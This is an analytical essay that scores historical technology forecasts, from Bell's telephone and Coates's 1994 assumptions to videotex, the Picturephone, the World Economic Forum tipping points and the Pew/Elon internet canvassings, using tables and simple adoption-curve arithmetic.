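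Many enthusiasts made a different mistake by thinking of the telephone as a way to broadcast. Bell impressed the judges at the 1876 centennial exhibition in Philadelphia with a recitation from *Hamlet*, and the first transmission from Boston to New York was a tune on an organ. In Hungary in 1893, Theodore Puskas set up a telephone newspaper, which sent subscribers news, stock prices, concerts and lectures. It eventually had more than six thousand subscribers, so the idea was reasonable. Radio later did the same job without wires, and the telephone became a tool for conversation between two people.

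The novelist Edward Bellamy expected the telephone to let people sit at home in slippers and dressing gown and choose among that day's public entertainments from every city on earth. The telephone did not do this, but his forecast of how people would spend their evenings looks excellent, since radio, television and the internet each brought it closer. An effect that many people want can come from a technology that had not been invented when the prediction was made.

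Pool concluded that the best forecasters were the few who considered the technology and the market together. Bell's 1878 letter to prospective British investors is a good example. He pointed out that gas and water already reached houses through mains under the streets, with a branch pipe to each building. He argued that telephone wires could follow the same pattern, linking homes, shops and factories to a central office that would connect any two of them, and later linking the central offices of different cities. He started from services people already paid for and considered whether the telephone could be delivered and sold in the same way.

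Bell had an advantage over outside forecasters because he and his partners could build what he described. His letter was partly a business plan, and the companies that followed it helped make it come true. The letter also predicted how people would connect and use telephones, which is only part of predicting what telephones would do to society.

An invention's social effects were hard to judge even after the event. The telephone could let a company move its offices to a downtown tower, far from its factory, but it could also let the company move them to a suburb. Someone who predicted either result could find supporting cases. Pool, quoted in American Heritage, thought that explaining the past was almost as hard as predicting the future.

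### Machines that arrived with unexpected consequences

In 1968 the Foreign Policy Association, an American educational organisation, published *Toward the Year 2018*, in which leading scientists described the world fifty years ahead. The historian Jill Lepore reread it in 2018. Her two main conclusions, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, were that most of the machines the contributors expected had been invented, and that most of those machines had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968".

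WSHU's radio interview with Lepore, *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (2018), lists pocket computers and long-distance face-to-face calls among the predictions that had come true, and climate control and a widely adopted universal language among those that had not. Lepore said the contributors had treated many of the devices they predicted as possible solutions to hunger, inequality or political division, or at least as unconnected with those problems. She thinks some of these devices have made the problems worse.

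Lepore's account is useful for this comparison because the predicted machines were built. When a forecast of social effects fails because nobody built the device, we learn little about how well the forecaster understood society. Here people used the devices, and the expected benefits still did not follow. But Lepore did not count forecasts or publish a scoring rule. She also includes some hopes that contributors had attached to a technology, which were not statements about what would happen by 2018. Someone else could check her conclusion about the machines fairly easily, but her conclusion about their consequences would be harder to check.

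The contributors who best predicted what technology would be able to do were cautious about predicting its social effects. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs expected the transmission of pictures and text, and the remote control of computers, to become almost as universal as the telephone, but he admitted that he could not guess what this would do to the world. Pool, the scholar of the telephone, predicted in his chapter that by 2018 it would be cheaper to store information in a computer than on paper, and that a researcher at a desk would be able to combine records of people's purchases, school results and employment. He declined to say whether the researcher would have the legal right to do so.

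Both capability forecasts came true well before 2018. Neither man made a definite prediction about society, so neither can be marked wrong about it. Lepore considers the refusal to think about consequences the book's great failure. A more favourable review on the history site Bunk credits the book with foreseeing computing as part of daily life, including an upheaval in privacy. Pool usefully identified the conflict between knowledge and privacy fifty years early, but he did not predict how it would turn out, which would have been harder and could have been proved wrong.

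### Eighty-three assumptions about 2025

A later list allows a closer look because it covers both technology and social change, and its target date has passed. Joseph Coates, who had worked at the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, ran a three-year project on science and technology for 18 large organisations that wanted a best guess about 2025 as well as a range of possibilities. *The Highly Probable Future* (Coates, 1994) set out 83 assumptions for their planning, on subjects ranging from genetics and robots to migration and war.

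In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines reviewed the list in 2009, about halfway to the date. He had worked on the project, and he added 24 forecasts that the team had considered slightly less probable. He judged that 4 of the 107 forecasts were already happening, 8 were coming soon, 71 were on track and 24 needed "a boost". Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, had counted 23 hits among 34 forecasts from a 1967 magazine, or 68 percent. Hines had rated 66 percent of his forecasts as on track, and he took the similarity as a sign that futurists are more accurate than people think. He later conceded on his blog, Hinesight, that Albright's much lower figure had thrown "a little cold water" on the idea.

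The two percentages measure different things. Cornish marked forecasts right or wrong after thirty years, while Hines's "on track" rating in 2009 was itself a forecast, and sometimes a hopeful one. Hines rated a global currency as on track because of the euro, and online voting as on track because Florida's trouble with punched ballots in 2000 had pushed election officials towards electronic machines.

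Washingtonian's *In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025* briefly and informally reviewed the list when 2025 arrived. The magazine found Coates most accurate about technology, and counted the worldwide broadband network and online communities as his main successes. It found he was wrong to predict universal health care in the United States, affordable factory-built homes and a growing world middle class that would make politics more stable. It also faulted him for failing to predict loneliness, distrust and the rise of authoritarian governments.

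Several of those failures have little to do with technology, so they support the usual view less strongly than they appear to. Universal health care and a global currency, for example, were not expected to result from any machine. Forecasts like these are about society but not about technology's effects, so they can't show whether people are bad at predicting those effects. The magazine's verdict on longer lives is also doubtful. It marked Coates wrong because life expectancy in advanced nations "has gone down". Life expectancy fell during the pandemic, but in most rich countries it is still higher than it was in 1994, and Coates had said only that more people would live to their mid-eighties.

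The table below shows twelve of the 83 assumptions, four of each kind, that are clear enough to judge without much argument. Because the list had a 31-year horizon, a forecast that comes true up to eight years after 2025 still counts as right but late. A forecast marked "wrong so far" had not come true by 2025 but will count as late if it does by 2033.

| Kind | Forecast for 2025 | Hines in 2009 | Verdict |
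|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machine translation works for many practical vocabularies, better in text than in speech | On track | Right on time |
| Capability | Scientists work out the genomes of typical plants, animals and microorganisms | On track | Right on time |
| Capability | Scientists identify the genetic links of all human diseases | On track | Wrong so far |
| Capability | Engineered foods match each consumer's taste, nutritional needs and health | Needs a boost | Wrong so far |
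| Adoption | Broadband reaches the advanced nations and the better-off elsewhere | Already happening | Right on time |
| Adoption | Computers manage tax filing, reporting and collection | On track | Right on time |
| Adoption | Online surveys and voting are universal in advanced nations, and some places use them for elections | On track | Partly right |
| Adoption | Factory-made housing is the norm in advanced nations | On track | Wrong so far |
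| Effect | The most harmful crimes are increasingly economic and computer-based | On track | Right on time |
| Effect | Electronic links support countless virtual communities worldwide | Coming soon | Right on time |
| Effect | Recycling and reuse dramatically reduce the extraction of virgin materials | On track | Wrong so far |
| Effect | Electronically assisted referenda influence US national decisions | Needs a boost | Wrong so far |

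Some of these verdicts need explanation. Estonia has let citizens vote online in national elections since 2007, so the prediction about some jurisdictions came true, but most advanced nations still rely on paper or polling stations. In England and Wales, fraud and computer misuse now make up about half of the offences in the main crime survey. The world extracts roughly twice as much raw material as it did in the mid-1990s. The United States has never held a national referendum, electronic or otherwise.

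Two forecasts of inventions and two forecasts of social effects came true on time. This tie is weak evidence, since a different selection of twelve forecasts could easily have broken it. The forecasts of social effects that came true were also not very daring. In 1994 people were already meeting in online communities and computer crime was already growing, so Coates only had to predict that both trends would continue. The two predicted effects that did not happen would have required whole industries or a national government to change course.

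The results differ much more sharply by field. Of the seven forecasts about computing and networks, five came true and one was partly right. Of the five about biology, food, housing and materials, only the one about genomes came true. Twelve forecasts are too few to prove anything, but the pattern agrees with Albright's. Whether a forecast concerned computing seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it concerned an invention or a social effect.

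Interim ratings were also a poor guide to how the forecasts in the table turned out. Hines considered eight of the twelve on track in 2009. By 2025, four of those eight had come true, one had partly come true, and three had not.

Coates's best-known success is left out because its wording is confusing. He wrote that expert systems would develop until machine learning would "mimic or surpass human learning". Expert systems were programs that followed rules written by human specialists, but the learning machines that became so capable by 2025 came from a different branch of artificial intelligence, which trains networks on large amounts of data. Hines said that machine learning would have to both mimic and surpass human learning for the forecast to be on track, although Coates wrote "or". Washingtonian said Coates was right about AI but called his example, a toaster that learns how dark its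 owner likes each kind of bread, underwhelming.

### Whether effect forecasts only look worse because they are vaguer

A reasonable objection is that forecasters may predict social effects just as well as inventions, but word those predictions so loosely that scorers mark them down. Far more people can agree on whether a satellite broadcasts to homes than on whether a country has become more democratic.

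The effect of vague wording on a forecast's score depends on the scorer. A strict scorer will mark an ambiguous forecast wrong, a lenient one will accept any reading that came true, and a third will exclude it. Wise seems to have excluded such forecasts. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, many old forecasts were too ambiguous to check, and he gathered ones that he could judge right or wrong. If so, he removed the vaguest forecasts of effects before scoring, and the rest were still less accurate than the forecasts of technical change. Borderline wording could still have influenced some of his verdicts, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

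Vague capability and adoption forecasts are common too. Albright's judges disagreed widely about the forecast of "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any new exercise machine could satisfy. Book and Frontani decided against grading the 244 early internet predictions they collected because they found most of them impossible to measure. Their example was the technologist Nicholas Negroponte's forecast that users would program software agents to compile personal electronic newspapers, which is about how people would use the technology rather than how society would change.

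The scores that Hines collected from more than a dozen fellow futurists are better evidence for the objection. They gave the 107 forecasts an average of 3.42 on his five-point scale, compared with his own 4.05. Their scores differed from his by 0.12 points on automation and information technology, 0.20 on population, and 1.17 on worldwide tensions. Professional futurists judging the same forecasts in the same year largely agreed about computers but disagreed about conflict and cooperation. Some of that disagreement must come from the wording of the forecasts. Hines himself complained about terms such as "widespread" and "commonplace", and wanted forecasters to define them.

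Precise wording makes a social forecast easier to score but not easier to get right. Coates predicted that an accident or attack would spread nuclear contamination and score at least 5 on a scale he invented, on which the Three Mile Island accident scored 0.5 and Chernobyl 3. Nothing worse than Chernobyl happened, so the forecast was clearly wrong. He also expected energy use per person in the advanced nations to fall to 66 percent of its 1990 level, and it fell by much less than a third. But his forecast of about 8.4 billion people in the world was only about 2 percent too high. Population, like energy use, is a total for the whole of society, but it changes slowly, and about half of the people who would be alive in 2025 had already been born when he wrote.

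A forecast can also specify a cause and a direction and still be impossible to check. In 1946 Ogburn predicted that aviation would probably reduce the number of births "slightly". Caslon Analytics quotes the sociologist Daniel Bell's explanation of the reasoning: families had put off having children to afford a car, so some would do the same to afford an aircraft. Few families ever bought one, and births in the United States rose sharply in the following years. But even if private flying had become common, nobody could have separated a slight reduction from the effects of everything else that influenced the birth rate.

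A different explanation for Wise's result needs no vagueness at all. An effect forecast usually fails if the device never arrives. Imagine a forecaster who is right about half of all devices and, when a device does arrive, right about its effects 60 percent of the time. If the effects cannot happen without the devices, the hit rate for effects is

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30,

well below the 50 percent for devices. The forecaster would look worse at predicting society, despite being slightly better at it.

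To separate the two, a scorer would have to look only at technologies that people built and used. The telephone and the 1968 volume come closest to such a test. In both cases the device worked, but many people were still wrong about its uses or effects, which suggests that machines that were never built don't account for all the failures. Neither case gives a hit rate for effects to compare with the one for devices, so nobody can tell from them how much of Wise's gap would remain.

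The distinction may matter less to someone who has to act on a forecast of social effects. If a town plans for a change in how people live and the forecast turns out wrong, it doesn't help the town to learn that the forecaster understood society well but misjudged the engineering.

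## Predicting how many people will use a technology

A town planning for a new technology needs to know how many residents will use it, and by when. Somebody can usually count the users, but adoption forecasts are often hard to score because forecasters don't make clear what counts as use.

### From availability to dependence

A technology is available once people can buy it or sign up for it, and first use begins with the earliest customers. It is in common use when a large share of the population uses it regularly. People depend on it when they would lose something they need by going without it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Falling Through the Net* (2000) described an early form of dependence, in which people without the internet were at a growing disadvantage because so many Americans used it for education, business and job searches.

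A prediction can be right about one stage of a technology's adoption and wrong about another. Suppose someone had written in 1969, "By 1971 Americans will be calling each other on picture telephones." AT&T began selling its Picturephone in Pittsburgh in 1970, and a year later the city had 33 of them, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. The prediction would have been right about availability and first use but wrong about common use.

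The unit of measurement also matters. The Commerce Department counted households and individuals separately because a household with internet access may include people who never go online, and people without access at home may go online at work or in a library.

### The adoption curve

When a technology succeeds, its use tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while there are few users for others to learn from, speeds up as they multiply, and slows again when few non-users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

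F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

F(t) is the share of people using the technology at time t, K is the highest share it will ever reach, r is the growth rate, and m is the time at which use reaches half of K. If everyone will eventually adopt the technology, K is 1. A forecaster who knows today's share, F₀, can then calculate the wait until half the population uses it:

years to 50 percent = ln((1 − F₀) / F₀) / r

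Suppose 1 percent of people use a device today, so the numerator is ln(99), or about 4.6. If early use grows by about 40 percent a year, r is 0.336 and the device reaches 50 percent of people in 13.7 years. If it grows by about 30 percent a year, r is 0.262 and it takes 17.5 years. After the first year, use would be 1.4 percent in the faster case and 1.3 percent in the slower one, a difference of one person in a survey of 1,000.

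Forecasting earlier makes the problem worse. Starting from 0.1 percent, adoption takes 20.5 or 26.3 years to reach 50 percent at the same two growth rates. The result also depends on the ceiling, the share of people who will ever want the device, and forecasters can learn almost nothing about it from early sales figures. If the ceiling is 60 percent, adoption at the faster growth rate takes about 17 years to reach 50 percent instead of 13.7. If the ceiling is 40 percent, adoption never reaches 50 percent.

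For household internet access in the United States, a logistic curve works well about one year ahead but is far too high three years ahead. Nextgov's *Groups still falling through the Net* (2000) reports that 26.2 percent of households had access in December 1998 and 41.5 percent in August 2000. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, reaches 50 percent in about June 2001. The Census Bureau found just over 50 percent that September. But the same curve gives about 73 percent for October 2003, and the actual figure was about 55 percent.

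All of this assumes that the technology succeeds. Elton (1991) reviewed the methods that telephone companies and their consultants used in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, and pointed out that a curve based on earlier products gives only an upper limit on demand, because people bought those products. Elton thought the key problem was to estimate the chance of any significant demand.

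### Home information services in 1982

In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, published a study of two services that put text on a screen at home. Teletext sends pages one way, along with a television signal. Videotex is two-way, so users can request pages, send messages or place orders. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, commissioned the study for $226,000, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982). The researchers estimated that 40 percent of American households would have videotex by the end of the century, according to a New York Times story circulated in HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an early electronic mailing list.

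The forecast looked badly wrong within four years. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder launched a videotex service called Viewtron in October 1983 and announced its closure in March 1986, when it had just over 20,000 subscribers (Los Angeles Times, *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service*, 1986). Poynter (2003) puts the cost at more than $50 million. Times Mirror, another newspaper company, abandoned its Gateway service at about the same time. Americans then had some 12 million home computers, but only about 1 million of their owners had the modem needed to connect to a telephone line (Los Angeles Times, *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*).

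Lauren Weinstein, an engineer, anticipated some of this when replying to the forecast on the mailing list within days. Weinstein pointed out that most trials gave households the service for free, and expected acceptance to change a great deal once companies charged for it.

Viewtron was losing money when it closed, even though it was growing quickly. It had only about 3,000 subscribers six months earlier, and a forecaster who extended that growth would have predicted millions of subscribers before long. An adoption curve can't predict how many people will use a service if nobody is willing to keep paying for it.

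Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982) reported another, shorter-term forecast from the Institute, that homes with two-way cable television would increase from 60,000 in 1981 to 10 million by 1990. This was wrong, as two-way cable stayed rare until cable companies began selling internet access in the late 1990s.

By August 2000, however, 41.5 percent of households could use the web to get information, send messages and shop. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, used the forecast on his blog The Technium to ask whether we have videotex now. We do by the Institute's broader definition, since the study also used "videotex" for "the class of systems that provide electronic information to the home", and included CompuServe, an online service for people with personal computers.

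A reasonable rule is to count a substitute if it does what the forecaster said the service would do and fits the forecaster's definition. The web meets both conditions, so the 40 percent forecast came true on time. A forecast limited to the television-based systems of 1982 would have been wrong. Elton explains that the broader kind of forecast is safer because a class of services fails only if every service in it fails. One of the television-era systems, Minitel, did succeed in France because the state gave telephone customers free terminals.

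The forecast of 40 percent was close to the actual figure of 41.5 percent partly by luck. Household access was rising so fast that the same forecast for the end of 1998 would have been 14 percentage points too high.

### Picture telephones, paper and working from home

AT&T's forecasts for the Picturephone were far less accurate. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives a lower forecast for 1975, 50,000 sets in 25 cities, but the same million for 1980. AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationally in 1973, and all the forecasts in both accounts were wrong.

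The Picturephone worked. It showed a black-and-white picture on a screen about five inches square, though the picture took some 300 times as much transmission capacity as the voice. *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of Bell Laboratories Record, from AT&T's research arm, reported that users of 41 sets in a trial at the manufacturer Westinghouse were enthusiastic. But someone with one of the 33 sets in Pittsburgh could call only 32 others. Noll's *Anatomy of a failure* concluded that the Picturephone failed because people did not need it, not because of its technology or cost. *Prospects for video telephony*, a reply by other researchers, argued that Noll had overstated the case and that people at home would probably use video mostly for routine social calls.

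The second view has proved more accurate. In April 2021, 81 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had made video calls since the start of the pandemic. That figure includes people who made only one, so it is stronger evidence of first use than of common use, but it still implies far more than three million users. Video calls on phones and laptops count here under the same rule that counts the web as videotex, and they came more than thirty years after AT&T's last date.

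Julius Molnar, a senior Bell Labs executive, made a bolder prediction in the 1969 issue that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication and make many trips unnecessary before the turn of the century. This was still wrong eight years after his deadline. Molnar predicted both that people would adopt a new technology and that they would give up an old one, and giving up the old one often takes much longer.

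Predictions of a paperless office failed in the same way. In 1975 George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, told Business Week that in 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk. The Death of the Copier's *The Office of the Future* (2008) reprints the article. Pake's prediction accurately described a manager's desk in 1995. The article also quoted Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, who expected business use of paper for records and correspondence to be declining by 1980. *The Paperless Office of the Future, Still* (2011) cites Giuliano's forecast alongside a trade magazine's 1970 claim that electronic devices would largely replace business paper by the end of that decade.

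Both forecasts about paper were wrong. The screens arrived, but people used them to write documents that they then printed. American use of printing and writing paper kept growing for most of the next 25 years and began to fall only around 2000, though it has fallen steeply since. Recycling Today's *AF&PA reports paper production boost, capacity decline* says that US capacity to make such paper dropped below 10 million tons for the first time in 2023, and the industry association AF&PA reported that shipments fell another 8 percent in 2025. These totals include paper for books and magazines, so they are only a rough guide to how much paper offices use.

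Giuliano also predicted that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990. This prediction cannot be judged, because a bank in 1990 typically kept its accounts on a computer and its letters in a filing cabinet, and Giuliano did not say how to weigh the two.

Working from home took even longer. In 1978 The Economist, in an article reposted as *The office of the future is coming in dribs and drabs* (2015), wrote that office workers could in theory already work from home electronically, but that the separate machines could not yet communicate with one another. The Institute for the Future was more confident in its 1982 study, which described a home of 1998 that was also a workplace, where men and women did much of their work at a terminal.

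Taken as a forecast of common use by 1998, the Institute's prediction was fairly clearly wrong. According to the Census Bureau, the share of workers who mainly worked at home was 2.3 percent in 1980, when many of them were farmers, 3.3 percent in 2000, and still only 5.7 percent in 2019. The pandemic pushed it to 17.9 percent in 2021, and by 2023 it had settled at about 14 percent.

Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* (2014) was more favorable, listing work at home among the projections that would sound familiar. The Institute had correctly described who would work at home, such as programmers and analysts, and how it would free them from fixed hours. It had also written that "much more work" would take place at home than in 1982, which is easier to defend if evening emails count as work at home. Pew was judging the description, while the census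 figures measure how many people fitted that description.

The technology for doing most office work at home was widely available by about 2010, so a lack of it can't explain why the share of people working from home was still low in 2019. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2015 would have missed the jump that followed, and one who predicted 15 percent for 2021 would have been about right only because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

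### Driverless cars and the size of the fleet

In 2015 most respondents to a World Economic Forum survey expected driverless cars to make up 10 percent of all cars on US roads by 2025. They had reason to be more cautious, because vehicles are replaced slowly. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. At that rate, reaching 10 percent would have taken almost two years if every new vehicle had been driverless, and about nine years if a fifth had been.

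In late 2025, American robotaxi companies had a few thousand driverless cars on the road, or roughly one vehicle in 100,000. The forecast is wrong so far. It would count as late only if nearly every vehicle Americans buy in 2027 and 2028 were driverless.

The mistake was more about how many people would use self-driving cars than about what the cars could do. Passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco could ride in driverless cars well before 2025, so a forecast that such cars would exist by then was right.

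### The World Economic Forum's tipping points

World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) gives the results for all 21 questions in the survey, including the one about driverless cars. A council of the Forum listed "tipping points", moments at which a technology would reach mainstream society. In March 2015 it asked people when each would happen and received 816 responses. Answers ranged from "it has already happened" to "20+ years" and "never". The report describes the respondents as executives and experts from information and communications technology, while World Economic Forum's *5 ways tech shifts are impacting humanity* (2015) adds young people and academics.

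The Forum published an average expected year for each item, but these averages are too early because they exclude everyone who answered "never". The share of respondents who expected an item within ten years is more useful, though it isn't a probability, because a respondent who thought an event barely more likely than not counts the same as one who was certain.

The table covers the whole list. With a ten-year horizon, an item that comes true by 2028 will count as right but late.

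| Tipping point | Share expecting it by 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The first example exists** | | | |
| Robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Hospital robots already filled prescriptions in 2011 | Cannot be judged |
| 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Cars with large printed parts, but none wholly printed | Partly right |
| Government replaces its census with big-data sources | 82.9% | Denmark has used population registers since 1981 | Cannot be judged |
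| Implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | None | Wrong so far |
| Transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | None | Wrong so far |
| Government collects tax via a blockchain | 73.1% | The Swiss canton of Zug has taken bitcoin since 2021 | Right on time |
| City of over 50,000 with no traffic lights | 63.7% | Thimphu, in Bhutan, already had none in 2015 | Cannot be judged |
| AI machine on a company's board | 45.2% | Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave one a vote in 2025 | Right on time |
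| **A given number or share** | | | |
| 10% of people wear internet-connected clothes | 91.2% | Still rare | Wrong so far |
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91.0% | Google ended free unlimited photo storage in 2021 | Wrong so far |
| 1 trillion sensors online | 89.2% | About 20 billion connected devices | Wrong so far |
| 10% of reading glasses online | 85.5% | Under 1% | Wrong so far |
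| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | About 74% use the internet | Wrong so far |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 81.1% | Far below 5% | Wrong so far |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 80.7% | Roughly 60% worldwide | Wrong so far |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | About 74% | Wrong so far |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 78.2% | About 0.001% | Wrong so far |
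| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | Auditors use AI, but people still sign | Cannot be judged |
| Appliances take over half of home internet traffic | 69.9% | Video takes most of it | Wrong so far |
| More trips by car sharing than by private car | 67.2% | Private cars far ahead | Wrong so far |
| 10% of world GDP on blockchains | 57.9% | Crypto assets equal to about 3% | Wrong so far |

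Two of the 17 predictions that can be judged came true on time, a strict hit rate of 12 percent. Both were among the five predictions that something would happen for the first time. None of the other 12, which predicted a given number or share, came true on time.

Popularity among the respondents was not a good guide to accuracy. More than 80 percent of them expected each of eleven items by 2025, but none of the eleven was judged right on time. The item the fewest respondents expected, the AI board member, did come true.

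It is easier to predict that something will happen for the first time than to predict what share of the world's population will use a technology, because a first needs only one success anywhere. Suppose that each of 200 governments has a 1 percent chance of trying to collect a tax by blockchain within ten years. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Having many candidates doesn't help in this way when a first depends on an unsolved engineering problem, because the same obstacle stops everyone who tries, as it has with the printed liver.

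Predictions that something will happen for the first time can come true without meaning much. The Forum listed the first city without traffic lights under smart cities, and was thinking of cars and roads that coordinate over the internet. Thimphu has no traffic lights, but it uses police officers and roundabouts instead. Three of the eight firsts cannot be judged because, before anyone answered the survey, something had already satisfied the wording but not the evident meaning.

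The score of zero out of twelve also makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because the Forum chose the thresholds. The share of the world's people online rose from the 43 percent quoted in the report to about 74 percent in ten years. If the Forum had set that threshold at 70 percent, the respondents would have been right. About nine in ten adults in the United States now own a smartphone, so the smartphone forecast would have been right if it had covered only that country. But the forecasts for connected clothes and driverless cars would have been wrong at any plausible threshold.

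### Whether forecasters were mainly too early

Most of these failures look like errors of timing. Video calling, falling paper use and large-scale work from home all came about twenty to forty years later than forecasters predicted. Online shopping had a shorter delay. Poynter cites a study from the videotex years in which Booz Allen & Hamilton predicted that electronic retailing would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s. American online spending passed that level only in the early 2000s.

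Some predictions were wrong about the direction of change as well as the date. Free unlimited storage, which some respondents expected, has become scarcer since 2015. A service also often succeeds only after it has changed a good deal. Elton noted that companies first saw videotex as a way to deliver published information, but messages between users turned out to be very important to it.

Other forecasters underestimated how many people would use a technology. In the late 1970s, Elton writes, technical experts expected electronic mail to become much more popular than fax because it needed far fewer bits to send a page of text. Fax spread faster, probably because it was easier to learn and had fewer competing standards. The Economist later reported that in the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile phones in use by 2000. By then the United States alone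 had more than 100 million subscribers.

Collections of old predictions make underestimates like McKinsey's look rarer than they are. *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly* (Cuth, 2026) lists dated forecasts, most of which named too early a year, including a cluster from 2014 to 2018 that predicted self-driving cars by about 2020. But Cuth chose forecasts because they had not come true by their dates, and had not yet verified most of the sources, so the list can't show how often forecasters are early. It would also leave out an underestimate like McKinsey's, because a forecast that is far too low comes true ahead of time.

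Another reason to expect a lopsided record is that companies publish forecasts for products they are trying to sell. AT&T, Xerox and the videotex publishers all had money at stake. People who doubt that a product will sell seldom make dated predictions. Invention & Technology's article on the Picturephone, written when internet video calls were still a niche product, says that most people don't want to see the person they are talking to. It gives no date, so nobody can score it, but it underestimated video calling about as badly as AT&T had overestimated it.

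## Predicting how the internet would change people and institutions

The internet's effects on people are much harder to measure than the number of people online. Between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center ran four canvassings that asked internet experts what life would be like in 2020. Many of the questions were about effects, such as whether people would be more intelligent or more tolerant. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviewed eight of the topics at the end of 2020. Rainie and Anderson had also run the original canvassings, so they were partly checking their own work.

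### What the experts agreed to

The organisers began with people who had made public predictions about the internet in the early 1990s. They added members of technical bodies such as the Internet Society, and later recruited through Facebook and Twitter.

In the first two canvassings, respondents agreed or disagreed with paragraphs describing the world of 2020. Anderson and Rainie (2008), in *The Future of the Internet III*, explain that they tried to pack several ideas into each paragraph to provoke discussion, and warn that the result "is not a formal forecast". In the last two canvassings, respondents chose between two opposing scenarios. In 2014, Pew and Elon went on to ask about privacy and jobs.

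The largest majority in the review came when respondents chose between two opposing statements about the internet and intelligence. In *The Future of the Internet*, Anderson and Rainie (2010) report that 81 percent of 371 experts, and 76 percent of all 895 respondents, chose the statement that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence, with people who have access to more information able to "become smarter and make better choices". Only 16 percent of the experts chose the alternative, that the internet would not have enhanced intelligence and might even be lowering the IQs of heavy users.

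As in the World Economic Forum's survey, the 81 percent is a share of votes, not a probability. Suppose that 81 out of 100 experts think it has a 60 percent chance of coming true, and the other 19 think it has a 10 percent chance. Their average probability is

0.81 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.505,

or about even. If the 81 had been 95 percent sure, the vote would have been the same but the average would have been 0.79.

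The pairs also didn't offer a third outcome. The first statement ended with the assertion that the American writer Nicholas Carr, who had asked in a magazine article whether Google was making people stupid, was wrong. A respondent could choose it just to reject Carr's claim. Axel Bruns, a media scholar, wrote that search engines don't make people stupid, but don't automatically make them smarter either.

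Some survey respondents chose the outcome they hoped for rather than the one they expected. In 2011, 51 percent of 1,021 respondents chose a scenario in which Western technology firms that helped authoritarian governments monitor or block protesters would face significant penalties in other markets. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of Corporate Responsibility*, many of them called this their hope, and a significant number said they expected the opposite scenario, which 39 percent had chosen. The result would have been reversed if 7 percent of all respondents had switched to the outcome they expected.

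### Nine scenarios for 2020

The eight topics cover nine scenarios, because the organisers asked about virtual reality twice. The longest allowance for lateness ended at the end of 2024, so the verdicts below are final. The percentages for intelligence and the 2007–08 scenarios include only invited experts, and the rest include all respondents.

| Scenario for 2020 | Asked in | Agreed | Disagreed or chose the opposite | Verdict on the scenario |
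|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% | 16% | Cannot be judged |
| People are more tolerant, largely because of the internet | 2007–08 | 32% | 56% | Wrong |
| Western firms face penalties if they help authoritarian governments against protesters | 2011 | 51% | 39% | Wrong |
| The world is one online space, and English displaces some languages | 2005–06 | 42% | 57% | Wrong |
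| Virtual reality makes most people in advanced communities more productive, but many become addicted | 2005–06 | 56% | 39% | Wrong |
| Most well-equipped users spend part of the day in augmented or virtual worlds | 2007–08 | 55% | 30% | Wrong |
| Knowledge workers willingly drop the line between work and private time, and benefit | 2007–08 | 56% | 29% | Partly right |
| Networks connect perfectly, and anyone anywhere has very cheap mobile service | 2005–06 | 56% | 43% | Partly right |
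| Online cooperation makes institutions significantly more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% | 26% | Cannot be judged |

Most respondents were right to reject the scenario about tolerance. Its stated signs of greater tolerance included less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. The FBI recorded about 7,800 hate crime incidents in the United States in 2008, 8,300 in 2020 and 11,700 in 2024, although changes in police reporting may explain part of the rise. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, more than in any earlier year since 1946. Tolerance did grow in some ways, though much less than the scenario predicted. American support for same-sex marriage, for example, rose from about 40 percent in 2008 to 67 percent in 2020.

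They were also right about English. It accounted for about 80 percent of internet content in the mid-1990s, but 61 percent of websites in 2020 and about half in 2025. Those shares don't show whether any language has lost speakers, and a small language can lose speakers to Spanish or Mandarin as easily as to English. China's blocking of foreign websites is enough on its own to rule out a single online space. David Clark, one of the internet's early engineers, gave a better forecast in his written answer than the scenario did. He expected English to be the common language, local languages to spread online, and people to use translation for simple purposes. Google released its translation service a few weeks after the canvassing closed.

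The respondents' predictions about technology firms were less accurate. In 2019 Apple removed an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police, after criticism from Chinese state media. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition group's voting app under pressure from the government. Both companies drew criticism, but neither suffered significant penalties in other countries. Vogels and colleagues cite 213 internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019, and the campaign group Access Now counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Shutdowns are weaker evidence, because governments usually order local network operators, rather than Western firms, to carry them out.

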